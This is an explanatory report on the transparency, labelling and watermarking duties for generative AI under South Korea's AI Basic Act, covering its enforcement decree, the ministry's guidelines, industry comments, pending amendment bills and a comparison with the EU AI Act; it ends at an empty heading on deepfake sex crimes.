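# Labelling and watermark rules for generative AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act

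## What do the rules require, and who has to follow them?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, supports the country's AI industry and places duties on businesses that supply AI. Under the transparency rules in Article 31, a business that offers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) must tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative AI, and must label the output. Stricter conditions apply to output that people could mistake for a real photograph or recording. The label may be something people can see or hear, such as a logo or a spoken notice, or in many cases a digital watermark or line of metadata that only software can detect. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

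### Three layers of rules

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was promulgated on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect. Article 31 sets out the transparency duties in general terms and leaves the methods of notice and labelling, and the exceptions, to a presidential decree. This Enforcement Decree is legislation and binds businesses as the Act does. MSIT's Transparency Guidelines, one of five sets of guidance that the ministry issued in January 2026, give worked examples for different kinds of service. They have no legal force, but MSIT is also the enforcer, so a company that follows them has little reason to expect trouble. Only the guidelines are "interpretive rather than legally binding", a description that the American lawyer Andrew Eichen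 applies to both them and the decree in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

The Ministry of Science and ICT released a first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025 and draft guidelines nine days later. It then took public comments on a revised draft from 12 November to 22 December, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The president signed the final version, Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect.

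Accounts conflict on what the president signed. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, has an entry on the signing (*President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*) that covers only starting dates, a repeal and transitional arrangements. In another entry, it describes the promulgated decree as having no transparency provisions. If that were right, there would be no detailed rules for applying the duties in Article 31.

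The signed decree almost certainly covers more than dates and repeals. Both of the tracker's entries cite only the supplementary provisions, the closing articles that deal with dates and transitions. But the *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, published three weeks after the signing, summarises the main body. It places transparency in Article 23, the computing threshold for very large systems in Article 24 and the rule on domestic representatives in Article 29. These were Articles 22, 23 and 28 in the November draft, so each number has risen by one, as it would if the drafters had inserted a single new article earlier in the text. The tracker's first entry also mentions an appendix on digital medical devices, which a decree about dates and repeals would probably not need. On 24 December, the ministry announced that it would make only minor amendments to the draft,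 according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). The transparency provision to look for is therefore Article 23, though comments written in 2025 refer to the same rules as Article 22.

A later amendment seems to have left Article 23 alone. In May 2026 MSIT published a draft revision of the decree, due to take effect on 21 July together with changes to the Act itself. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a newsletter on that draft, lists five main changes:

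- a wider definition of groups with poor access to AI
- preference for AI products in public procurement
- help with the cost of AI services
- venture funding for start-ups
- conditions for setting up AI research institutes

None of them concerns notice or labelling. According to the table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the new articles in the amended Act are in the chapter on industrial support. The law firm was describing a draft, so a late addition is possible, but nothing in the ministry's plans suggested one.

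### The duties in Article 31

Article 31 imposes three duties. Quotations below are from the English translation in Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026).

| Provision | When it applies | What the business must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31(1): advance notice | It offers a product or service that uses high-impact AI or generative AI | Tell users beforehand that the product or service "operates based on" such AI |
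| Article 31(2): labelling | It offers generative AI, or a product or service that uses it | Label the output as "generated by generative AI" |
| Article 31(3): realistic output | It uses an AI system to provide sound, images or video "difficult to distinguish from reality" | Give notice or a label "in a way that users can clearly recognize" |

The duties can apply together. A company that runs a public video generator must give advance notice for the service and label each clip. If a clip looks real, the label must meet the stricter standard in the third paragraph, with some latitude for artistic works.

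Article 31 mentions high-impact AI only in its first paragraph, which requires advance notice. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields that the Act lists. These fields include medical devices, hiring, loan assessments, transport and the assessment of school pupils, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A system that scores loan applicants produces no picture or recording that anyone could mistake for a real one, so the advance notice rule is the only part of Article 31 likely to matter for it.

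### Developers, AI-using operators and users

All three duties fall on "AI business operators". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, translated the definition in its comments on the draft decree (CCIA (2025)). An operator is a company, organisation, individual or state body in a business related to the AI industry. It is either an AI developer, which "develops and provides artificial intelligence", or an AI-using business operator, which uses a developer's AI to offer its own AI products or services. Many English texts call the second kind a "deployer".

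Shin & Kim name Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT, as developers. They name Wrtn Technologies, which sells a writing service that runs on AI models, as an AI-using operator. A company that builds a model and also runs a service on it is both a developer and an AI-using operator.

A user is someone who receives an AI product or service, and users have no duties under Article 31. The term covers more than private individuals. For example, a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user even if they earn a living from the videos and show them to millions of people, because they do not supply an AI service. OpenAI is the operator, and the YouTuber does not have to label the videos for the audience.

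Shin & Kim give a longer example from MSIT's guidance, in which a film needs an actor to look decades younger. One company develops the technology that recognises and alters faces, which makes it a developer. A second company turns that technology into a de-aging service for film-makers, which makes it an AI-using operator. The film company that uses the service to make the film is a user. The streaming platform that carries the film has no transparency duty, and neither does the subscriber who watches it. The legal duty therefore ends when the service provider hands labelled material to the film company, and nobody who deals directly with the audience has to tell them that AI was used.

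A business is an operator, and has to inform its users, when the AI runs inside the product that the public uses. This includes a game company whose characters converse through AI or whose game generates content as people play, and an entertainment agency with a virtual singer that chats with fans. Shin & Kim caution that each case depends on what a business actually does, and a studio that makes films and also sells an AI tool could be an operator for the tool but not for the films.

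Critics of the draft decree, in comments published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, objected that many institutions count as "users" and so need not even explain their use of AI. These include hospitals that diagnose with AI, employers that hire with it and banks that assess loans with it. The classification also weakens advance notice. If a bank buys a scoring system, the vendor has to notify the bank, which already knows the system uses AI. The loan applicant is not the vendor's user and so has no claim to a notice under Article 31(1).

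### Which operator carries the duty?

The Act is less clear about how developers and AI-using operators should divide the work. CCIA and the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, pressed MSIT on this in 2025.

CCIA said the term "AI business entity" was too broad and that the Act and the drafts used it inconsistently. It wanted the decree to place transparency duties on deployers alone. A developer, especially one abroad, often cannot see how a customer has built its model into an application. The customer may have retrained the model and designed the screen where the output appears, and would then be the only party able to put a sensible notice there. CCIA proposed replacing "AI business entity" with "deployer" in the article itself and defining "user" as the person who finally receives the product, so that a firm building AI into its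 own service would not count as a user.

BSA, the software alliance, was much happier than CCIA with the same draft decree and guidelines. Its comments of 2 October 2025, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025), welcomed a passage in the guidelines that assigned the duty to the business finally providing an AI product or service to users. BSA took this to mean that the developer of an underlying model has no duty under Article 31 when another company offers the product. The two groups disagreed mainly because CCIA was objecting to the wording of the decree, which is legally binding, while BSA was relying on non-binding guidance.

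By December BSA had gone further. Its comments on the revised draft, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), asked MSIT to limit the duty for realistic output to material that someone makes public, and to place it on whoever posts or distributes that material. BSA argued that the supplier of a tool cannot know where a picture will appear or whether viewers could reasonably take it for real, and that a supplier who has to guess will put warnings on everything. The argument has some force, since the YouTuber knows what the video is for and OpenAI does not. But the proposal would have moved the duty from operators to people who do not have it under the Act, and it is hard to see how a decree could do that without an amendment to the Act. BSA also objected, on high-impact AI rather than labels, to an unclear division of roles in draft Article 26(3), which let an AI-using operator rely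 on a developer's safety measures unless the operator had significantly changed the system.

The ministry made most of its concessions in the guidelines. After the comment period, it listed the definition of AI businesses and the transparency duties among five contested issues, and MLex reported that the ministry would try to address as many comments as possible in notices and guidance. The Transparency Guidelines then changed more than any of the other four sets, according to a law-firm newsletter published by Chambers. The final version makes clear that the duty does not apply to users. It also sets looser labelling rules for output that stays inside a service than for output that people download or share. According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the responsible party is whoever offers AI products or services directly to users, and the rules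 do not cover people who use AI as a tool for work or creative purposes.

One of CCIA's requests was that a single clear marking satisfy both the general labelling duty and the duty for realistic output. The November draft of the decree, as BSA reproduced it, already allowed this by waiving the general label where an operator had marked realistic output in a way that users clearly recognise.

The Act's own definitions exempt users from the duty. A developer that only supplies other businesses is exempt under the guidelines alone, which MSIT can rewrite, so its exemption is less secure than CCIA wanted. Shin & Kim write that the duty applies to the operators that ultimately deliver a product to end users, but they also list the developer of the de-aging technology among those who must comply, although another company sells the service. These statements are consistent only if that developer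 also serves users directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Providers outside Korea

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign providers of chatbots or image generators with users in Korea must give the same notices and labels as domestic providers, whatever their size. The Act's only general exclusion is for AI used solely for national defence or security.

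Size does matter for a separate obligation, the appointment of a representative in Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a page of American government advice for exporters, a provider with no Korean address or office may need one if it meets any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year
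- an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

A provider that MSIT has fined for ignoring an order may also need a representative, whatever its size. BSA had asked the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users, but the ministry did not do so for the first threshold. The representative's tasks listed by Shin & Kim concern large-scale systems and high-impact AI, not notices and labels, so a foreign provider must handle its Article 31 duties itself whether or not it has a representative.

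### Advance notice and its exemptions

Advance notice covers the product as a whole, and the operator gives it before use. Shin & Kim list three places where Article 23(1) of the decree and the guidelines allow it: in the terms of service, contract or sign-up process; on the screen of a program or app; or, for a service on physical premises, on a notice that people will clearly see before they start. The firm's February summary adds user manuals and the product itself. The September draft, in CCIA's translation, extended "premises" to any spot "within a range reasonably related" to the place of service and allowed the minister to recognise other methods.

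Any one of these methods is enough, so an operator can meet the whole duty with a sentence in its terms of service. This makes compliance easy, but it gives little protection to anyone who never sees a label, because many people accept the terms without reading them. The duty is still the only one of the three whose breach can lead directly to a fine.

Shin & Kim list two exemptions in the final decree, each of which can lift all or part of both the notice duty and the labelling duty. The first applies where the use of AI is apparent from the name of the product or service, text on the user's screen, the exterior of a device or the output itself. The operator of a service with "AI" in its name can therefore fairly argue that it needs no separate notice. It is less clear whether the name alone could also excuse missing labels, because "all or part" leaves the extent of the exemption open.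 The second exemption covers AI that an operator uses solely for its own internal business. A company that builds a chatbot for its staff need not notify them, but the exemption would no longer apply once customers could use the chatbot.

Both exemptions were in the drafts, and the law firm BKL reports the same two in the guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT's November draft also included a power to add exceptions by public notice as technology develops. Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree does not mention that power.

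In both rounds of comments, the industry group BSA asked for a further exemption for minor edits that don't change the material's meaning. In December it gave the examples of a photographer who uses AI to blur number plates and a journalist who uses it to subtitle a press conference. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for standard editing, and BSA warned that without one Korea's rules would be stricter than Europe's. The request is reasonable, since a label on a brightened photograph does little to show whether the scene is real, but neither of the decree's two exemptions clearly covers such edits. CCIA, another industry group, wanted compliance with equivalent foreign disclosure rules to count in Korea. The decree has no exemption for that, and the International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare notices in Korean before they launch.

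## How must AI-generated text, images, video and audio be labelled?

Advance notice covers a service as a whole, but the label that Article 31(2) requires concerns its output. Article 23(2) of the decree, which Jeong Ju-yeon (2026) reproduces in *AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, gives the operator a choice of two:

- a label that people can perceive
- a label that a machine can read, plus at least one notice, in text, speech or a similar form, that generative AI produced the output

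The notice in the second option concerns the output itself and is separate from advance notice. For exported files, Shin & Kim say it is given at the time of download.

### Logos, metadata and invisible watermarks

A visible logo or caption is the simplest label. The operator's software adds a small mark or a few words to the picture, or a spoken sentence to a recording. Anyone who looks or listens can notice the label, but it takes up part of the work.

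Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an industry standard for recording a file's origin this way. An image generator that supports C2PA attaches a cryptographically signed record stating which tool made the image and that AI was involved, without changing how the image looks. The signature depends on both the record and the image, so if someone alters either one, the signature no longer matches. Anyone can read the record with a program or website that supports the standard, but a screenshot of the image does not include it.

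An invisible watermark is part of the content. Software changes the brightness of many pixels, or the shape of a sound wave, by amounts too small to notice and in a pattern that a detector can find later. In text, a developer slightly biases the model's choice between equally suitable words, and a detector looks for statistical traces of that bias. A watermark in an image can survive some compression and cropping. However, a detector usually recognises only its own system's watermarks, and the company that controls the detector decides who may use it.

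The industry group BSA wants policymakers to help consumers recognise and use watermarks, digital fingerprints and secure metadata. Until many consumers do, machine-readable labels will mostly help platforms, journalists and investigators, who have a reason to check for them.

### Output that stays inside the service

Only the guidelines set looser rules for output that stays inside a service, since the decree's two options do not distinguish such output from exported output. MSIT published the guidelines on 21 January 2026 and a revised version six days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

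Inside the service, an operator can put the label on the output or on the screen around it. Shin & Kim list the accepted methods:

- For a chatbot, the operator gives a notice at the start or keeps a logo in the chat window. It can also state on the service screen that an AI model generates the data in real time, or use a pop-up explanation where space is short.
- For a voice assistant, it gives a spoken or on-screen notice before use and need not repeat it at each exchange. A speaker or household appliance with a built-in assistant carries the statement on its exterior.
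- In a game or virtual world, it identifies an AI character in the character's name or opening dialogue. If the game has AI voices, it tells players when they start, for example at login.
- For a productivity tool, such as one that helps to draft documents, it shows a logo in the interface and gives a notice before use. It need not label each output.

The rule for productivity tools is the most lenient and the hardest to reconcile with the Act, since Article 31(2) requires a label on the output. MSIT's best legal support is probably the exemption in Article 23(4) of the decree for services whose screen already makes the use of AI apparent. The rule is sensible, because labelling every suggested sentence would make these tools tiresome to use.

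### Output that people download or share

If people can export the output, the operator has to label the file itself, even if the service already displays a notice, because the on-screen notice is not included in the file. The labelling methods depend on the medium, again according to Shin & Kim's account of the guidelines.

| Exported output | Label that people can perceive | Label that software can read |
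|---|---|---|
| Text file | Statement in the document header | Entry in the file's metadata |
| Computer code | Statement in the project description or code comments | None listed separately |
| Image | Logo or similar mark in the image | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Audio | Brief statement at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
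| Other files, such as slides | Statement at the beginning or on the first slide | Metadata field, such as author information |

An operator that relies on the right-hand column must also give the notice at download. It cannot rely on that column for deepfake output, which always needs a label that people can perceive.

The listed methods for labelling text assume that the operator supplies a file. They do not cover an answer copied from a chatbot into an email, because the copied words carry no header or metadata. A watermark in the choice of words could survive copying if the passage were long enough, but the guidelines do not call for one.

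While an AI-generated cartoon is on the app's own screen, a logo or a line of text in the interface is enough to label it. When the user saves the picture, the operator can comply in either of two ways. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that both are allowed for animated or webtoon images that are not deepfakes.

If the app uses a visible label, it puts a small "AI-generated" caption in the corner of the saved image and need not show anything else at download. A friend who receives the cartoon from the user also sees the caption.

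If the app uses a machine-readable label, it saves a picture that looks unmarked but contains a C2PA record or an invisible watermark. When the user presses the download button, the app displays a sentence saying that generative AI made the image. The user, who asked an AI to draw a cat, already knows this. A friend who receives the picture might not know, and will see no label unless they check the file with suitable software.

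### Are invisible marks worth the trouble?

Many companies are still unsure how to comply. By September 2026, MSIT's support desk for the Act had received 461 online queries, of which 212 (46%) concerned the transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 ‘해석 공백’* (Jo Byeo-ri, 2026). Those 212 include questions about advance notice as well as labels. The next largest group, 117 queries, was about whether a system counts as high-impact AI. Far more businesses offer generative AI than high-impact AI, so one would expect more queries about transparency. The figures do not measure how many companies break the rules.

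The desk's answers may be of little help to companies that did not ask. Digital Today reports that MSIT keeps its consultations confidential to protect trade secrets. Jeong, a specialist at the start-up support organisation Startup Alliance writing in a personal capacity, found that businesses struggle to find worked cases on the exemptions. MSIT could publish anonymous versions of its answers without exposing trade secrets.

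Jo reports a complaint that the extra notice makes invisible marks impractical. A company that embeds an invisible watermark must also tell the user in words that AI was used, while a company that puts a visible logo on the picture needs no further notice. Jeong adds that businesses are unsure whether metadata alone satisfies the law and may add visible marks to be safe.

The decree is fairly clear that metadata is enough only if one notice comes with it. The broader complaint is also overstated for an ordinary app, which can put the notice beside the download button instead of on the picture. An illustrator then still gets a clean image, which is the main attraction of an invisible mark. The burden is heavier for a service that delivers thousands of files automatically and has no screen to show the notice on. Giving a single notice when the customer opens an account looks risky for such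 a service, because the decree's wording ties the notice to the output.

Another objection is that a company that builds an app on another firm's model often has no control over how the model generates its output. An unnamed lawyer told Jo that it would be more efficient to put the duty on model developers, who have the technical means to embed invisible watermarks. This argument is strong for text, where the watermark depends on the model's choice of words. It is weaker for images and audio, because an app company can run watermarking software on a finished file. It is weaker still for metadata, because the guidelines accept an "AI-generated" label in a metadata field, which takes a few lines of code to add.

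Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party legislator, introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would require AI developers to apply machine-readable marks and companies that build services on their models to apply labels that users can recognise, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. On 28 September, a National Assembly committee was still reviewing a bill with these provisions, Jo reported.

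The bill would assign each mark to the business best placed to apply it, but companies could no longer choose between a hidden mark and a recognisable label. The cat cartoon can now leave the app with only a hidden mark and a sentence shown at download. Under the bill, the developer would have to add the hidden mark, and the app company would have to provide a recognisable label. The decree that followed would determine whether a line of text on the screen was still enough for that label. Jeong had warned in April that requiring both kinds of mark would add to the industry's costs, and wanted companies to remain free to choose.

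### When does an edit need a label?

Article 31(2) covers output that generative AI has "generated". It is less clear whether this includes a report written by a person after AI has corrected the grammar. Jeong lists many such cases, including summaries, machine translation, speech-to-text, text-to-speech, camera filters and online shop recommendations. Jeong thinks a tool that converts information from one form to another differs from one that invents new content, and she notes that discussions on international standards tend to limit generative AI to systems that create something new.

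The Act defines generative AI as a system that produces new text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data, according to ITIF's summary in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*. A system that only sorts the products a shop displays creates no such output, so it should need no label under Article 31(2). Translation and text-to-speech are harder to exclude because they produce new text or sound.

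Jeong proposes exemptions for low-risk uses, and those for spelling correction, titles and brightness adjustments are easy to accept. But she would also consider exempting public-interest services such as AI "care calls", in which an automated voice telephones people who need support. That exemption would remove the label where it is most useful, because an older person living alone may well take the voice for a human caller, however good the purpose of the call.

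Kim Woo-young, a legislator from the Democratic Party, introduced a narrower bill with 16 colleagues on 8 July 2026. It would exempt AI that only assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning, according to Park Soo-hyung (2026) in *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화*. He argues that the law should stop people from hiding their use of AI without discouraging its use as an ordinary creative tool. His bill was one of nine proposed amendments to the Act introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Ahn Se-jun reported that on 7 August seven were before the science committee and two were still in a public notice period.

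The examples of simple editing behind the bill are colour correction, tidying up a picture and generating a background. Generating a background does not belong with the other two because it can change the meaning of a photograph, for example by placing a politician at a rally they never attended. As Park describes the two exemptions, an operator would need to satisfy only one, so it could argue that background generation is standard editing however much it changes the scene. The National Assembly could prevent this by requiring operators to meet both conditions.

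MSIT may be able to exempt spelling correction or colour adjustment without waiting for the bill. According to Jeong, the exemptions in Article 23(4) of the final decree include further exceptions that the minister recognises by public notice, a power that also appeared in the November draft.

### Screenshots from games

Under the guidelines, an operator must label AI output that leaves its service. Some games generate scenery or dialogue during play, and players share screenshots and clips from them. At a seminar on 18 August 2026, someone asked the law firm Hwawoo whether the requirement covers a screenshot with some AI-generated elements.

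Moon Young-soo (2026) reports in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* that the firm's lawyer did not think screenshots of a game made with AI need a watermark. The lawyer argued that a game blends so many elements that a perfect real-time watermark is close to impossible, and that a screenshot is merely a record of someone's play. The lawyer advised putting a general notice on the loading screen, in the terms of service or on the game's information page, and keeping internal logs of where the game uses AI.

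This is a private firm's opinion and does not bind MSIT. The argument from purpose is reasonable, especially when a player captures the screen with their phone's own software, without the game company's involvement. The technical argument is less convincing for a share button inside the game, because the company controls the file that the button creates and could add a small caption to each one without working out which parts of the picture came from AI. The guidelines also require a label on exported output even where the service has already told its users about AI, so a notice on the loading screen may not be enough. Until MSIT rules on the question, it is safer to caption files created by the share button.

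### Should labels be compulsory at all?

ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes broad technology regulation, wanted the National Assembly to remove the compulsory disclosure rules from Article 31. While the decree was still a draft, it argued that watermarks and labels are fragile, differ between countries and give a false sense of security because they do not address specific harms such as disinformation. It wanted MSIT to promote voluntary standards such as C2PA, fund digital skills education and write separate rules for particular harms.

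Fragile labels are a real problem, but files also lose C2PA metadata easily, whether the standard is voluntary or mandatory. Korean operators can already use C2PA for their machine-readable labels. Jeong fears that official promotion of the standard would raise costs for start-ups and favour large companies. In a statement quoted by Asia Business Daily, MSIT defends watermarks only as "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes, a reason that applies much more to realistic video than to cartoons.

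### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union has since made marking compulsory too. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (Lee and Nam, 2026).

The European rules give different duties to the company that provides an AI system and the business that uses it. The provider must build the system so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. It must also mark generated text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form that other systems can work with. The business that uses the system must add a visible label to deepfakes, and to AI-written text on public affairs that it publishes without substantial human review. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) describes these duties in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화*, with comments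 from two Korean law firms.

Jung Won-jun of the law firm Lee & Ko said that the European mark and label cannot replace each other. In Korea, an operator can usually choose between them. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would therefore move Korea closer to Europe, although its second set of duties would apply to service companies, not to everyone who publishes a deepfake professionally. According to Kang Ji-won of the law firm BKL, Korean film companies that merely use an AI service do not have to provide a label for their audiences, whereas the European guidelines require labels when films and advertisements reach the public.

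Kim Woo-young's exemption closely resembles the exemption for standard editing in Article 50(2) of the European law. In Europe, that exemption lifts only the provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark, and a business that publishes a deceptive edit may still have to disclose it. Korea places no such duty on publishers, so if it copied the exemption without further safeguards, a misleading picture could reach the public without anyone having to label it.

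Kang thinks the Korean rules most urgently need clearer exemptions, and wants MSIT to list exempt cases such as translation, grammar correction and small changes of style. Jung would go further and presume that companies following a recognised standard comply. European companies that sign the EU's code of practice can already use it to help show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are equally adequate.

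Jung also told Kim Mi-jeong that light rules in Korea could be expensive for Korean exporters, which would have to develop their products twice. The risk is greatest for a company that relies on visible logos in Korea, because it would have to add machine-readable marks before selling in Europe. A company that starts with machine-readable marks has less to do, because it can use the same marks in Korea for output that nobody would mistake for reality and add one sentence at download.

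## What is different for deepfakes and for artistic works?

For most exported output, an operator can choose between a label that people notice and a hidden mark with a notice. The guidelines remove the hidden option when the output could pass for a real photograph or recording. Article 31(3) of the Act sets this stricter duty but allows artistic and creative works to carry a less obtrusive label.

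### What counts as a deepfake?

Article 31(3) applies when an operator uses an AI system to provide virtual sound, images, video or similar output that is "difficult to distinguish from reality". Korean lawyers call such material deepfake output. The operator must tell users clearly that AI produced it.

The legal test for a deepfake concerns only how real the output seems. This is wider than the everyday meaning, which is usually a fake of a real person, often one intended to deceive. Neither the English translation in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* nor the Korean wording in Shin & Kim's Korean newsletter mentions an intention to deceive or a real person's likeness. An invented newsreader or a street flooded by a storm that never happened can therefore be deepfake output. The deepfake paragraph also covers any AI system, whereas Article 31(2) covers only generative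 AI, so it can apply to a face-swapping tool even if the tool alters pictures instead of generating them.

The test is unclear in borderline cases. It does not specify whose judgment counts, and a picture that fools someone glancing at a phone may not fool a photo editor. It is also unclear whether realism concerns style or content. For example, a photorealistic dragon looks like a photograph, but nobody would take it for a real animal.

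BSA objects that a supplier cannot know what viewers will believe, which is a fair point about pictures like these. The objection is weaker for most other pictures, because a company can usually tell from the user's request whether the result will look like a photograph or a cartoon. The practical answer is to put a visible label on everything photorealistic. A few harmless pictures, such as photorealistic dragons, would then carry a label they may not need, but that seems acceptable because software can apply the rule automatically.

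### How clear must the label be?

Article 23(3) of the decree gives operators two criteria, in Shin & Kim's summary:

- Users must be able to check the notice or label easily, by sight, by hearing or with software.
- The operator must take into account the main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances.

Neither criterion sets a minimum size or specific wording. An app for small children might need a spoken notice because many of them cannot read, and a small logo would not help blind users.

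The reference to "main users" limits the protection. A company that offers a professional video tool can design its label for adults who work with video, even though a clip may later reach children or elderly people on a social network. Those viewers are not users under the Act's definition, so the decree does not clearly require the company to consider them.

The decree's mention of software is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which, for deepfake output, accept only labels that people can perceive. A company that put only an invisible watermark on realistic pictures could argue that the decree is binding and the guidelines are not. That argument would probably fail, because the Act itself requires a notice or label that users can clearly recognise, and users would find the watermark only if they suspected a picture and ran it through a detector. The decree's wording on software could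 still cover a video player that reads a hidden mark and displays a caption.

Video has the strictest rule. An ordinary AI video needs only a notice at the start, but a realistic one needs a logo or similar mark throughout. Shin & Kim's English newsletter refers to the entire playback, but the Korean version and Digital Today describe the requirement as covering only the AI-generated part. A ten-minute travel video with a 20-second AI scene would therefore need the logo for those 20 seconds. Continuous marking helps people who start watching halfway through or see only an excerpt.

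The rule for sound is looser. Shin & Kim list no timing requirement for realistic voices beyond the usual brief statement at the start, so trimming the first few seconds of a cloned-voice recording removes the label. Repeating the statement throughout would spoil many recordings, but adding a second one at the end would make the label a little harder to lose.

These rules apply only to files that leave the service.

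Animation and webtoons (online comics that readers scroll through on a phone) may carry invisible marks if they are not deepfakes. KoreaTechDesk, a news site about Korean start-ups, calls qualifying works "non-deceptive". The distinction depends on realism, so calling a work animation is not enough to qualify it. A photorealistic scene in a cartoon series would need a label that people can perceive, unless the exception for artistic works applied.

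### The exception for artistic works

If a deepfake is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the operator may give the notice or label in a way that does not hinder the work's display or enjoyment. The operator still has to disclose the use of AI. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, describes the exception as a rule about how notice is given, and a commentary from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan also states that art still requires notification.

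According to Shin & Kim, the operator of an artistic video can show the label at a different time from the main content or use an invisible method. For example, the label could appear in the opening titles or closing credits.

Asia Business Daily reported that clear, human-recognisable labels are mandatory for deepfakes "without exception". This is correct about the duty to disclose, which covers all realistic output, but it does not mean that every realistic video must show a logo from beginning to end. The Act allows a different manner of disclosure for art, and a ministry's guidelines cannot remove that option.

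It remains unclear whether an invisible mark alone is enough for an artistic work. Shin & Kim list non-visible methods as permitted, but also state in their summary of the export rules that machine-readable methods do not apply to deepfake output. The more specific rule for art probably prevails. An operator can avoid the question by putting a readable line in the credits, which satisfies either interpretation.

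### One clip in three settings

If an AI system produces a realistic 30-second clip of a flooded subway station in Seoul, the label depends on who provides the clip and what it is part of.

| How people receive the clip | Who has the duty | What the label looks like |
|---|---|---|
| As a download from a public video generator | The company that runs the generator | A logo for all 30 seconds |
| As a scene in an interactive drama that uses AI to generate its scenes | The company that runs the drama app | A notice outside the scene, for example in the titles or credits |
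| As a scene in a film whose maker used an AI service | The AI service, when it supplies the clip to the film-maker | None required for the cinema audience |

The company behind the generator will find the exception hard to use, because when someone downloads a clip, the company does not know whether it is for a short film or a false news report. It could ask, but anyone can claim to be making a film. Putting a logo on every realistic clip is the safe default. The exception is more useful to a company that presents the finished work itself, such as the drama app.

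A film-maker who uses AI counts as a user under the Act and has no labelling duty, so the exception for artistic works makes no difference to them. They can leave AI out of the credits whether or not the film is art.

The exception can still help the film-maker indirectly, through the supplier. A de-aging service, for example, has to label the realistic faces it supplies, but no studio would want footage with a logo on every frame. Because the exception also covers output that forms part of an artistic work, the service should be able to deliver footage without a logo and disclose the use of AI in a less intrusive way. The disclosure then goes to the studio, which already knows that AI altered the actor's face, and the audience may never find out.

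### What is an artistic work?

The Act does not define "artistic or creative", and almost any generated video is creative in some sense. A broad reading would let operators move the label out of sight on most realistic clips, but a narrow one would require MSIT to judge artistic merit, which a science ministry is poorly suited to do.

Kim Woo-young's July 2026 bill, which would also exempt standard editing, would replace the term for artistic and creative works with "cultural products", as defined in the Framework Act on the Promotion of Cultural Industries, Park reports. Operators could label these products in the minimum way necessary, without hindering their display or enjoyment.

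A definition from an existing law would give film and game companies something to check their products against. But a law for promoting industries may fit a commercial film better than a student's experimental video, which has at least as good a claim to be art. The new term also would not settle the hardest cases, such as a fake news bulletin that its maker calls satire. A better test would be whether the work makes clear to its audience that it is fiction. People who watch a drama with titles and a cast list are less likely to mistake a scene of a flooded station for news than people who see the same 30 seconds without context.

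### Do labels devalue creative work?

Game and content companies fear that a visible watermark will distort how audiences see their work and reduce its market value, according to KoreaTechDesk. This fear is plausible, since people's interest in a work depends partly on who created it, as Bizhankook's column on Korean culture, *The Overflow of 'AI Creations', We Must Draw a Minimum Line*, observes. The column concludes that readers should at least know whether an author is human.

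The column makes the better argument. If buyers would pay less for a work once they knew that AI had made it, the seller is profiting from their ignorance. The companies' complaint is stronger when the label is misleading. Players who see "AI-generated" on a game may assume that AI produced every scene, even if it only voiced a single shopkeeper. A more exact label, such as "AI-generated voices", would solve much of this problem, and the guidelines already accept a notice about AI voices when players log in.

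The rules also do not require a visible label from many of the creators who fear one. Illustrators and webtoon artists are usually users with no duty of their own to label, and their tools can mark non-realistic pictures invisibly. The objection to visible labels matters most for realistic work and for game companies that run AI inside their products.

Asia Business Daily reports that MSIT responded to critics by calling watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against deepfakes, in line with practice in other countries. The ministry also promised to refine the guidelines with the industry during the grace period. Its response gives a good reason to label convincing fakes, but it does not address honest creators' worries about sales, which the exception for art does more to ease.

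### What can labels do about deepfake sex crimes?

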